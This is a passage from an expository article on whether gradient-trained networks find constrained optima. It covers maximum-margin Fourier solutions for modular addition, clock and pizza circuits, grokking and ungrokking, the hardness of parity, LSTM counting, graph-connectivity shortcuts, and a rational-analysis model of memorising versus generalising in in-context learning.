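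where U_k, V_k and W_k are the strengths of the waves with frequency k in u, v and w, and α_k, β_k and γ_k are their phases (how far each wave is shifted). The cosine is largest when α_k + β_k = γ_k. With a fixed budget of weights, the product U_k V_k W_k is largest when the three strengths are equal. The budget should also go to one frequency. Dividing it equally between two frequencies lowers each strength by a factor of 1.41 and each product by a factor of 2.83, so the two products together come to only 71% of the original.

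The best neuron therefore has cosine waves of one frequency in all three lists. Neurons of this kind still have to be combined so that all the gaps are equal. The function cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) expands into four products of three sines or cosines. Two neurons can compute each product, because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. That makes eight neurons per frequency and 4(p − 1) neurons for all the frequencies together, which is the width the theorem requires. As in the table for p = 7, all the wrong answers then tie. (The paper's appendix gives their sum as 0 instead of −1/2, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

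Every maximum-margin network must use every frequency. If all wrong answers have the same logit, the logits form a spike at the right answer, and a spike contains waves of every frequency. Each neuron supplies only one frequency, so the network needs at least one neuron for each. The maximum margin is √(2/27)/(√p(p − 1)).

For p = 7, the normalised margins of four networks that all add correctly are:

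| Network | Neurons | Normalised margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One frequency | 8 | 0.0055 |
| Two frequencies | 16 | 0.0117 |
| All three frequencies | 24 | **0.0171** |
| Addition table, two neurons per pair | 98 | 0.0079 |

The addition table here uses the best balance of weights within each neuron. Its logits are equal for all wrong answers and higher for the right one, so its output has the same form as the best network's. But for p = 71, the maximum margin is six times the table's.

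Morwani and colleagues then trained a network of 500 neurons on all 5,041 pairs for p = 71, with a small L₂,₃ penalty. Its normalised margin approached the predicted maximum of 0.00046. The input weights of every neuron had almost all their power at one frequency, and the neurons were spread almost evenly over the 35 frequencies. This match is more impressive than a match in loss because the prediction has no free parameters and covers the weights as well as the output. But the researchers added the penalty that the theorem assumes, so the result shows that training can reach the optimum of that objective, but it doesn't show that ordinary training has the same objective. They also trained on every pair, so the experiment doesn't test generalisation to new pairs.

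### Why the transformer used only five frequencies

Under the theorem, all frequencies should appear, but the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of 56. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the transformer had a different architecture and ordinary weight decay. The difference in the penalty may explain much of the difference in the number of frequencies.

Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights. In a network of order 3, replacing one neuron with two copies of the same total squared size cuts their combined output to 71%, so spreading the weights over more neurons now lowers the output for a given penalty. With F frequencies of equal strength and eight squaring neurons for each, the normalised margin is proportional to the gap divided by F^1.5. For Nanda and colleagues' five frequencies, the correct answer gets a sum of 5 and the best wrong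 answer gets 2.59, so the gap is 2.41 and the quotient is 0.22. For all 56 frequencies, the gap is 56.5 but the quotient is 0.13. Under the L₂,₃ norm the divisor would be F, and using all the frequencies would be better, with a quotient of 1.01 compared with 0.48 for the five.

If this is right, networks of order 2 trained with ordinary weight decay should use all the frequencies, because dividing a neuron's output among several copies doesn't increase their weight penalty. A ReLU network with one hidden layer has order 2. Morwani and colleagues trained one with ordinary weight decay, and it used all the frequencies about equally, although each neuron had only about 90% of its power at one frequency. A transformer multiplies more layers of weights together, so its order is higher. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also notes that one-layer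 networks without attention found every frequency, while one-layer transformers learned far fewer. The calculation is only suggestive, because nobody has solved the maximum-margin problem for the transformer.

### Parity of a few bits, and shuffles

Morwani and colleagues applied the same method to sparse parity, the parity of k particular bits out of n. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, the parity is the product of the k bits. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of all n bits and raises it to the power k. In the expansion of this power, only the term containing all k relevant bits helps, and its coefficient is k! times the product of their weights. Weight on any other bit is wasted, and the product is largest when the k weights have the same magnitude. A trained network with 40 neurons developed this pattern for 4 relevant bits out of 10, and its margin approached the predicted one.

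The method also extends to groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined, like the 120 shuffles of five cards. Irreducible representations take the place of frequencies. A representation assigns a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining shuffles, and it is irreducible if it doesn't break down into smaller ones. The shuffles of five cards have seven irreducible representations, including a trivial one. Morwani and colleagues proved that in a maximum-margin network each neuron uses only one representation and every non-trivial representation appears. Their proof requires at least 1,190 neurons for this group, and a trained network with 2,000 came close to the predicted margin. For some other groups, a condition of the theorem fails, and some representations don't appear at all, though each neuron still uses only one.

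### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that small changes to a transformer can change the algorithm it learns for modular addition. They used the name "clock" for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which requires multiplying a function of one input by a function of the other. Attention can do this multiplication. When Zhong and Liu's team replaced the attention weights with constants and trained the network on addition modulo 59, it learned a different algorithm.

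This other algorithm, the pizza, also places the numbers on a circle, but then it takes the midpoint between the two. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. The network finds the line with absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute. The two algorithms give different logits:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

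The extra factor shrinks when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. For two numbers 29 apart, it is 0.03 at frequency 1 but nearly 1 at frequency 2, where the same numbers are close together on the circle. Other circles can therefore compensate when the factor is small on one. The constant-attention network had 32.8% accuracy when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle and 91.4% when they kept three. On isolated circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

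Maximum-margin theory is compatible with both algorithms because they belong to different architecture classes. Morwani and colleagues' network has separate weights for the two inputs, so it can compute both x + y and x − y and cancel the terms that depend on a − b. A network that receives only the midpoint of two embeddings can't subtract them. If it squares and combines the midpoint's coordinates, it gets (cos wa + cos wb)² − (sin wa + sin wb)² = 2cos(w(a + b))(1 + cos(w(a − b))), which still depends on a − b.

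But it is easier to fit an explanation to the results afterwards than to predict them. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention gradually and found a fairly sharp change from pizza to clock, which occurred at stronger attention in wider networks. They attributed the change to the relative prominence of attention and the linear layers. Nobody has derived where the change occurs from a margin. Many of their networks used neither algorithm, although all the networks answered every validation question correctly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. Results also varied with the random starting weights. If two runs of the same design end with different algorithms, both can have the maximum margin only if the algorithms have equal margins.

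### Matrices or cosets?

A similar disagreement arose over networks trained to combine elements of a group. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that networks turn the inputs a and b into the matrices of a representation, multiply them, and give each candidate c a logit that is highest when c is the combination of a and b. Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, also studied networks trained on shuffles of five and six cards but proposed a different mechanism. A subgroup is a smaller set of shuffles in which combining any two gives another in the set, and combining all its members with one fixed shuffle gives a coset. In one neuron, each input's contribution was nearly constant within each coset of a subgroup of 20 shuffles, so it took only about six values over all 120 shuffles of five cards. Almost every neuron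 followed this pattern for some subgroup. In their account, the network works out the answer from the cosets the inputs belong to.

The theorem about groups doesn't settle this, because one neuron can fit both descriptions. Any list of 120 weights that is constant on the six cosets of that subgroup and averages zero lies entirely within one five-dimensional representation, so a neuron built from such lists satisfies the prediction that each neuron uses only one representation. The theorem restricts the weights to a representation but allows many patterns within it, and the two accounts differ about those patterns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* proposes that one abstract algorithm, based on approximate cosets, describes the various circuits that researchers have found for modular addition. If so, some of the disagreement is about the level of description.

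### Why generalisation can come late

The transformer trained by Nanda and colleagues got every training example right early on but did badly on new pairs until around epoch 10,000, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues first reported this delayed generalisation, known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the Fourier algorithm during training and found that it started to develop at about epoch 1,400 and was largely in place by epoch 9,400, while the test loss was still high. Test accuracy jumped when weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers.

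Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explained the delay in grokking by the efficiency of circuits (mechanisms inside the network), meaning how large a logit a circuit can produce from weights of a given size. In their account, grokking occurs when a network can either memorise or generalise, and the generalising circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn. The memorising circuit dominates at first. Weight decay then shifts weight to the more efficient circuit, even though the training loss is already close to zero.

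A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it should become less efficient as the training set grows, whereas a generalising circuit already gives the right answer for it. In the squaring network, an addition table that stores D pairs has a normalised margin of 0.385/D, while the Fourier network's margin doesn't depend on D. For p = 113, the two margins are equal at about 1,700 pairs, above which the Fourier algorithm is more efficient. A better way of memorising would raise this critical size, and a transformer with ordinary weight decay would have a different one.

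Varma and colleagues tested the idea on one-layer transformers, also with p = 113. Networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised, needed larger weights to reach a given logit as the training set grew, but networks that generalised did not. Varma and colleagues also predicted two effects that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported.

In ungrokking, a network that has already generalised goes back to memorising when it continues training on a subset of its training data smaller than the critical size. Networks that had reached 100% test accuracy fell to nearly zero, and the change was sharp. Ordinary forgetting after training on new data wouldn't explain this, since the experimenters only removed examples. The theory predicts that the critical size shouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay, because weight decay affects the memorising and generalising circuits alike.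 In the experiments, the curves for different strengths almost coincided.

In semi-grokking, the two circuits are about equally efficient, and test accuracy rises late to a middling level. The theory allowed for this but did not strictly imply it. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six clearly showed the effect, and in one of them, test accuracy settled at 83%. They suspect that many of these runs would have generalised fully with more training.

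Ungrokking is the stronger evidence, because it is a new effect and the account predicted both its threshold and its independence from weight decay. However, other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, although it is slower and harder to produce. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete and suggest, citing Lyu and Li among others, that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to weight decay's. The account also doesn't predict how long the delay will be or explain why it gets so much longer with less data. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) found that grokking weakens as the number of values being added rises from two to five.

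### Which frequencies come first

Maximum-margin theory describes the solution training should end at, and later work on modular addition derives more of how training gets there. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) analyses a two-layer network with squaring neurons that receives each number as a shifted copy of one fixed pattern. In an experiment with p = 20, the pattern consisted of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them one at a time, from strongest to weakest.

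In the usual setting, where each number has its own input, no frequency is stronger than another. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the single frequency in each neuron to a lottery-ticket mechanism, in which the neuron's random starting weights determine which frequency it ends up with. This mechanism can explain why each neuron has one frequency without referring to the final margin.

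The weights also don't have to be optimal to work. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with cosine weights, random input phases and the same rule for adding phases gives the right sum with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider. The proof holds for any choice of non-zero frequencies, so a very wide network can add correctly with just one, even though its margin would be far below the maximum for a large p. A trained network's use of waves is therefore weaker evidence for margin maximisation than the full set of frequencies and the predicted margin that Morwani and colleagues measured.

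## Does gradient training find the constrained optimum?

Anyone who calls a trained network optimal under its resource limits is making three claims. The existence claim is that some setting of the weights makes the architecture compute a certain function. The optimality claim is that this function is the constrained optimum. The reachability claim is that training ends at or near this function when it starts from ordinary weights and uses a realistic amount of data.

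Existence, optimality and reachability each need different evidence. A researcher can show that a solution exists by writing down its weights and checking them, as Liu and colleagues did for card shuffles. Showing that the solution is optimal requires an argument about every other setting of the weights, usually a proof that no network in the class can get below a certain loss. Showing that training reaches the optimum requires either a proof about the path the weights follow or many training runs from different starting weights. The runs are only informative if somebody has derived the optimum separately, because runs that all end at the same loss may all have found the optimum or all have got stuck in the same place.

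For the one-layer network that does in-context regression, the construction by von Oswald and colleagues settled existence, and the one-step theorems settled optimality.

### A case where training provably succeeds

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that the weights of one layer of linear attention converge to the global minimum of the loss under gradient flow, assuming normally distributed inputs and answers without noise. Gradient flow is an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

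This isn't obvious, because the loss is not convex, so going downhill could in principle end somewhere other than the minimum. The case of one number per example shows the problem. The layer's step size is the product of two weights, u in the attention scores and v in the output. With ten examples and inputs of variance 1, the loss is

1 − 2uv + 1.2(uv)²

which is lowest at uv = 5/6. Setting both weights to 0.913 gives the minimum loss of 1/6, and so does setting both to −0.913. Halfway between, at u = v = 0, the loss is 1 and the gradient is zero, so training that starts there never moves.

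Up to a constant factor, gradient flow changes u at the rate v(1 − 1.2uv) and v at the rate u(1 − 1.2uv), so u² − v² never changes. If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and their product rises when it is below 5/6 and falls when it is above, so it ends at 5/6. If they start at 0.5 and −0.5, they shrink to zero together and the loss gets stuck at 1. If their sizes differed even slightly, they would eventually move away from zero.

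With more numbers per example, u becomes a matrix and the two equations become a large coupled system. Zhang and colleagues choose starting weights that are not too large and that keep the two factors balanced throughout training, leaving other starting weights to future work. The trained layers of von Oswald and colleagues matched a gradient step without such a guarantee, which suggests that the special start is a convenience for the proof. For deeper linear networks, Ahn and colleagues characterised some of the points where the gradient vanishes but did not establish which of them training reaches, and Lyu and Li's margin theorem has the same gap.

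A network can reach the constrained optimum and still do badly at the task. Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient flow finds the global minimum for a layer with a single step size, even when the scale of the inputs changes between prompts. The layer does badly on such inputs, and more training would not help because the optimisation error is already zero.

### Functions that are hard to reach

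Parity is the standard example of training failing to find a solution that the network can represent. Hahn's early proofs that transformers cannot compute parity assumed either hard attention or a network whose output changes smoothly with its inputs. Chiang and Cholak showed in 2022 that layer normalisation breaks the second assumption and lets a transformer compute parity at every length, but they could not get training to find such a solution.

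*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains the difficulty with a measure called sensitivity. A function's sensitivity on a string is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of that length. For parity, average sensitivity equals the length n, because flipping any bit changes the output. For majority, which returns whether more than half the bits are ones, it grows like √n, since most strings are not close to a tie. For FIRST, which returns the first bit, it is 1.

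A transformer that computes parity must magnify the tiny change that one flipped bit makes to an attention average. Layer normalisation can do this, because it subtracts the mean from the list of numbers at a position and divides by their standard deviation. If the list is 0.500 and 0.501, the standard deviation is 0.0005 and the output is −1 and 1, which magnifies their difference 2,000 times. If a slight change to the weights then adds 0.01 to the first number, the output flips to 1 and −1.

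Hahn and Rofin proved that this fragility is unavoidable. For parity, either the weights or the magnification must grow with the length of the input. They also considered a network that computes parity with outputs of 1 and −1 and is wide relative to its depth. If all its weights move in a random direction, the average squared change in its output approaches 1 on long inputs, however small the move. This matches the squared error of a network that always outputs zero. The weights that compute parity therefore lie in a very narrow minimum of the loss and fill only a small volume of weight space.

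Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on four functions at lengths from 4 to 30, with ten random starts for each. The minima for parity became steadily sharper as the strings got longer. The minima for majority, FIRST and the mean were orders of magnitude flatter and changed little with length. They measured only runs that learned the function, so training can find parity on short strings. In 39 successful runs at length 25, the loss dropped suddenly just as sharpness jumped.

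The same account predicts how a network generalizes to strings it has not seen. Hahn and Rofin drew random yes-or-no functions of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. The transformers learned functions that were less sensitive than the true ones. New transformers trained on all 1,024 strings reached flatter minima when the labels came from the less sensitive function than when they came from the true one. When a transformer wrote out the running parity, each step depended on only a few symbols, and sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the task is still parity and only the sensitivity of each step has changed.

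The theorem holds in the limit of long inputs, covers encoders (transformers in which every position can attend to every other) and describes the loss near a solution. Hahn and Rofin say it does not describe the path that training takes.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, sharpened the claim about volume. They count the strings on which no single flip changes the output. Majority has exponentially many of them, while parity and FIRST have none. Kövér and colleagues proved that, once inputs are long enough, a transformer with random weights almost surely has at least

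N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of low sensitivity, where N is the input length, D the width and L the number of layers. The weights that compute a function with too few insensitive strings therefore have zero volume, and random initialisation will miss them. Kövér and colleagues call such functions provably unlearnable.

That conclusion should be read with caution, because it covers FIRST, which earlier experiments had found transformers learn well. Unlike those experiments, Kövér and colleagues keep the same weights for every length. To give the first position half of its attention among 1,000 others, a head needs a score about 6.9 higher than the rest, and among a million it needs 13.8. The required score keeps growing with length, so no fixed weights can reach it at every length, but a network trained for one length needs only a modest score. The guarantee also holds only for long enough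 inputs. For a width of 512 and six layers, the exponent is about 37.6, and N^37.6 is larger than the total number of strings until N reaches about 310, so the guarantee can't apply to shorter inputs.

Zero volume alone also doesn't prevent training from finding a function. In the regression example, the best weights lie on the curve uv = 5/6, which has no area, but gradient flow still ends on it because the loss falls smoothly on the way there. At uv = 0.8 the loss is 0.168, barely above the minimum of 0.167. For parity on long strings, weights very close to a solution can do as badly as a constant answer. The shape of the loss around a solution is therefore a better guide to whether training can reach it than the solution's volume is. However, Kövér and colleagues found that the bias towards insensitive functions persists after training, and their networks learned majority reliably.

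A large volume in weight space can also favour a solution. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) starts from the idea that networks generalise when good solutions fill much of the weight space. It counts the constraints that a wide network's weights must satisfy to imitate a narrow network running a program in C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs compile into transformers. The count leads to a bound on how many training examples are enough, so existence proofs of this kind can be informative about learning, at least for functions with short programs.

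### When the loss barely separates right from wrong

Parity training fails even though success would greatly lower the loss. In other cases, the correct solution lowers the loss very little. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, studied strings of n a's followed by n b's. They first set the weights of a small recurrent network, a long short-term memory (LSTM), by hand so that one memory cell counts the a's minus the b's. This network gives the correct probabilities for every n.

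They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the starting weights, the penalties, the stopping rule and other settings. The network with the lowest validation loss was trained on 1,000 strings, the largest of which had n = 21. It handled every string correctly up to n = 72. At n = 73 its count had drifted far enough that it began to accept strings with one b missing. On test strings with n up to 1,500, it got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right, while the hand-built network got all of them.

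Yet both networks had a training loss of about 0.358. In the process that generated the strings, each a–b pair is followed by another with probability 0.7, so about one string in 200 billion has an n of 73 or more. Errors on such strings add almost nothing to the expected loss.

Lan and colleagues go further and argue that the correct network is not an optimum of the usual objectives. This is true of the objectives that training minimised, which were losses on a finite sample. The hand-built network is the Bayes-optimal predictor on the full distribution, so no network in the class can beat it there. But if 31% of the choices in the sample happen to be stops instead of 30%, a network that predicts 31% will have a lower training loss than the correct one. One trained network did reach a slightly lower loss than the hand-built network, 0.357, but its test accuracy was only 65%.

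Penalties on weight size favoured the trained networks even more. The hand-built network uses weights of 127 to keep its counter from leaking, and a single weight of that size adds 16,129 to the sum of squares. Lan and colleagues reversed the ranking by replacing the penalty with description length, the number of bits needed to write the weights as fractions. In their code, 127 takes about 20 bits and 0.329 takes about 40, because 329/1000 has more digits. The hand-built network then had the better score, about 3,900 against 5,900 for the best trained one. They checked only flat slices of weight space around each network, so they can't rule out another network with a better score and worse behaviour.

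Gradient descent can't minimise description length directly, because the number of bits jumps as a weight changes. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) minimised it with an evolutionary algorithm instead. They found small networks for this language and several others, and proved them correct on every input.

### Shortcuts in place of a procedure

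A network can also learn a rule of thumb even when its architecture could run a correct procedure. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, gave transformers a graph (points, some joined by edges) and asked which pairs of points are connected by a path. The kth power of the matrix of edges shows which points are within k steps of each other. In the simplified transformer they analysed, each layer multiplies three copies of its current matrix, so L layers cover paths of up to 3^L edges. They proved that no such network with non-negative weights can be correct on every graph with longer paths.

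Ordinary two-layer transformers trained on random graphs of 20 points, with each possible edge present with probability 0.08, were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. On graphs made of two separate ten-point chains, they almost never got the whole graph right, although no path in such a graph is longer than 9 edges. Neither more layers nor an extensive search over training settings fixed this.

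Ye and colleagues trace the failure to the training data. The weights of their simplified network split into a part that follows paths and a part that predicts a connection between two points based only on whether both have many edges. They proved that graphs with paths of at most 3^L edges push training towards the path-following part, and that a large enough share of graphs with longer paths strengthens the edge-counting part. When they removed the longer-path graphs from the training data, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the exact procedure.

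The edge-counting rule may be part of the constrained optimum rather than a failure of optimisation. A two-layer network can't follow the path between two points 12 steps apart, but the number of edges at each point is still evidence that they are connected. The best two-layer network for data with many such pairs might well use both path-following and edge-counting. The proofs about gradients don't show whether it would, or how much weight it would give to each.

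The optimum is harder to identify for language models. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) reports that BERT, an early transformer language model, reached high accuracy on logic problems drawn like its training problems without learning the correct reasoning function. BERT relied instead on simple statistics of each problem that reveal much about its answer. The paper argues that such statistics can be countless and very complicated, so they are much harder to remove from the data than the long paths that Ye and colleagues removed.

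### Is training one of the resources?

One way to rescue the optimality claim is to count training among the limits. Lieder and Griffiths do something similar for people. They first define the best heuristic for the true environment, then relax the definition to the best heuristic given the information people have about that environment from experience and evolution.

The information available to a network is its training sample, which changes how we should judge the LSTM. Strings with n up to 21 do not guarantee that the pattern continues at n = 73. A learner has to assume that it does, for instance because it expects simple rules. Whether the trained network used its data well therefore depends on which environments one considers likely before seeing the data, and the theorist has to specify that too.

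A theorist can also add the optimiser, the number of training steps and the starting weights as constraints. Each addition shrinks the set of available functions. The objection is that the set eventually contains only the function that training produced, which is trivially the best in it. Calling the network optimal then adds nothing to a description of how it was trained.

The objection is decisive against a list of limits drawn up after the fact. It has less force when the theorist measures a limit separately and predicts what happens when it changes. Ye and colleagues derived the limit of 3^L from the architecture and used it to decide which graphs to remove, so the resource explanation was of some use there. By contrast, knowing that gradient descent couldn't find the counting LSTM in 3,360 attempts doesn't help us predict what it will find for another language.

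Lieder and Griffiths make a caveat that applies to both sides of this dispute. They write that adaptation constrains a mechanism only to the extent that performance is sensitive to changes in it. If many mechanisms do almost equally well, the outcome need not be resource-rational. The LSTM that miscounts at 73 is a clear case, since its errors barely affect the training loss. Another is an effect that Zhang and colleagues saw in larger transformers trained on regression, whose error rose sharply on prompts longer than any in training. They conjecture that the cause is the numbers that encode each position. Training adjusts the encoding of the hundredth position only if some prompt is that long, and otherwise leaves it at its random starting value. A theory of optimal behaviour could not predict those values, whether or not it included a training budget.

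Parity doesn't fit the caveat so easily, because performance does depend on the mechanism, and the gap between guessing and a perfect answer is as large as it can be. But a network that tracks 39 bits out of 40 does no better than one that ignores them all, because the missing bit is equally likely to be a zero or a one. Performance improves only once the mechanism is nearly complete, and gradient descent works by following small improvements. Predicting that training will struggle here requires knowing how the loss changes between the starting weights and the solution, which can't be determined from the loss at the optimum.

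## Can a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity predict what a network learns?

The theorems about in-context regression assume that every training input comes with new hidden weights. If the weights come from a fixed list instead, a network can do well either by learning how to do regression or by learning the list. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on lists of different lengths. The networks learned the short lists, but with long ones they learned regression, even though learning the list would have given a lower training loss.

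### Learning the list or learning the method

Raventós and colleagues call each set of hidden weights a task. They drew M tasks from a normal distribution before training, and every training input used one of them, with fresh examples and fresh noise. The Bayes-optimal predictor for this training distribution averages all M tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the examples in the input better. Ridge regression is Bayes-optimal only if the tasks come from the whole normal distribution.

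Suppose the list has three tasks, with hidden weights −1, 0.5 and 2, and the noise has variance 1. The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) fit the third task perfectly. From them, the predictor that uses the list estimates a weight of 1.99, while ridge regression estimates 1.67. The earlier examples (1, 3) and (2, 6) have a true weight of 3, which isn't on the list. Ridge regression gave 2.5 for these, but the predictor that uses the list estimates only 2.00, because 2 is the closest weight on the list.

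The main experiments used eight inputs per example, up to 16 examples, and a transformer with eight layers. With up to about 64 tasks, the network's loss closely matched that of the predictor that is given the list, and it did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More data per task made the network less like ridge regression below this threshold and more like it above. At 32,768 tasks, even the smallest training run showed the network each task about 3,900 times.

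The excess training loss could be approximation error or optimisation error, since nobody has derived the constrained optimum for these transformers. Experiments that changed the network give some evidence. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and adding layers or width raised it, but widening the larger transformer did not change its threshold. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, which suggests that a soft penalty matters as well as capacity. Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the network just remembers the tasks imprecisely. They replaced each task on the list with a small cloud of similar tasks, but the trained network still did better on new tasks than this blurred list did.

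### Generalisation that fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on synthetic data that a network could predict either from the context or from facts stored in its weights. In-context learning appeared first, then the networks switched to using the stored facts while the training loss kept falling. This order is the reverse of grokking, where memorising comes first.

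The same thing happens in regression. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on lists of tasks that varied in length. With 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the network specialised in its list. With 362 tasks or more, the network learned ridge regression and kept using it until training ended.

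A preference for simple solutions could explain why generalisation appears, and a preference for low loss could explain why it fades. Explaining both requires a rule for when one preference outweighs the other.

### A weighted average of two strategies

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed such a rule, based explicitly on rational analysis. They trained transformers on three kinds of problem and defined two ideal predictors for each. The memorising predictor assumes that the input comes from one of the D training tasks, and the generalising predictor assumes that it comes from the distribution that produced those tasks.

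| Problem | Input | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urns | Balls drawn from one of D urns | Judges which known urns are likely and predicts from their contents | Counts the balls of each colour, adds one to each count, and predicts in proportion |
| Regression | Noisy examples from one of D tasks | Averages the known tasks, weighted by fit | Ridge regression |
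| Classification | Noisy items with labels, then another noisy copy of one item without its label | Recalls the labels of similar items from training | Copies the labels of similar items in the input |

Suppose an urn has three colours and the input shows four red balls and one blue. The generalising predictor gives red a probability of 5/8. If the only known urn that fits has 80% red balls, the memorising predictor gives red a probability of about 0.8. In the account of Wurgaft and colleagues, a trained network's prediction is a mixture of the two:

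prediction = p × memorising + (1 − p) × generalising

With p = 0.25, the network would give red a probability of 0.67. The weight p is the posterior probability that an ideal learner would assign to the memorising strategy after training:

log(p/(1 − p)) = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps. ΔL is the average training loss of the generalising predictor minus that of the memorising predictor, so it is positive when the memorising predictor has the lower loss. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors in bits, and α, β and γ are free parameters.

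The part with ΔL is the evidence from training. For an ideal Bayesian learner, this evidence would grow in proportion to the number of training steps, N. But a neural network's loss typically falls in proportion to 1/N^α, and adding up these improvements over N steps gives a total that grows as N^(1−α). The formula therefore treats the network as if it learned from fewer steps than it took, though that smaller number keeps growing with training. The part with the K's is a prior preference for simplicity. Each strategy starts with a probability proportional to 2^(−K^β), so complex strategies are less likely but not ruled out.

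One step in the derivation sets γ equal to a constant divided by the loss of "the predictor", but the two predictors have different losses. If each had its own γ, the two loss terms would be equal and cancel, leaving only the complexities. The formula works because Wurgaft and colleagues use a single γ for both predictors and every D. This is a reasonable modelling choice, but it doesn't follow from the power law.

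### Measuring complexity with file compressors

The K in the formula is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that carries out a strategy. No algorithm can compute it in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues used an upper bound. They wrote each predictor in Python, removed comments and unnecessary spaces, and added any data the program needs, such as the contents of all the urns. They then compressed the combined code and data with each of four standard file compressors (lzma, bzip2, brotli and zstd) and took the smallest result.

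This penalises memorising more as the number of tasks, D, grows, because the memorising program must store a longer table. The generalising program needs no table, so its size doesn't depend on D. ΔL also shrinks as D grows, because a longer list covers the space of possible tasks more densely, so knowing the list helps less.

### A crossover with invented numbers

The following numbers are made up to show how the formula behaves. Let α = 0.5, β = 0.5 and γ = 10. Let the generalising program take 10,000 bits and the memorising program take 10,000 bits plus 200 for each task. Let ΔL be 0.04 with 100 tasks and halve whenever the number of tasks doubles.

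With 100 tasks, the memorising program takes 30,000 bits. The square roots of the two sizes are 173.2 and 100, so the complexity term is 0.693 × 73.2 = 50.7. The loss term is 10 × √N × 0.04, or 0.4√N:

| Training steps | Loss term | Log-odds for memorising | Weight on memorising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 40.0 | −10.7 | 0.00002 |
| 15,000 | 49.0 | −1.8 | 0.15 |
| 16,100 | 50.7 | 0 | 0.50 |
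| 18,000 | 53.7 | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 20,000 | 56.6 | 5.8 | 0.997 |

The network generalises for most of the first 15,000 steps and then switches to memorising within a few thousand. With 200 tasks, the crossover comes after about 184,000 steps, and with 400 tasks after about 1.9 million. Each doubling of the tasks multiplies the time by more than ten, because memorising takes more bits and gains less per step, and evidence accumulates more and more slowly.

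If every run stopped at 100,000 steps, the network trained on 100 tasks would have switched to memorising, while the one trained on 200 would still be generalising. An experimenter would see a diversity threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 tasks. On this account, the diversity threshold and fading generalisation are the same effect, and the threshold is the number of tasks at which the crossover time equals the length of training.

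Raventós and colleagues had argued against this reading because the threshold stayed where it was when they trained small transformers four times as long. With the invented numbers, however, training four times as long would move the threshold only from about 168 tasks to about 251. Their experiment could have missed a shift of that size, since it located the threshold only to within a factor of two. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that networks above the threshold keep moving towards both predictors during training, and approach the memorising one faster. The distance to ridge regression alone doesn't show this. The drift continued for as long as they trained the networks, but this doesn't show that it would eventually end in memorising.

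### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues compared the formula with trained networks on grids of conditions, each covering checkpoints from 11 training runs with between 4 and 4,096 tasks. They fitted α, β and γ on 80% of each grid and tested the formula on the other 20%. Its predictions closely matched the networks' outputs across 72 grids, with a mean R² of 0.97 in regression, a mean agreement of 0.92 in classification, and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn problem. The weight p also had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with a direct measure of how close each network was to the memorising predictor, although they hadn't fitted the formula to that measure.

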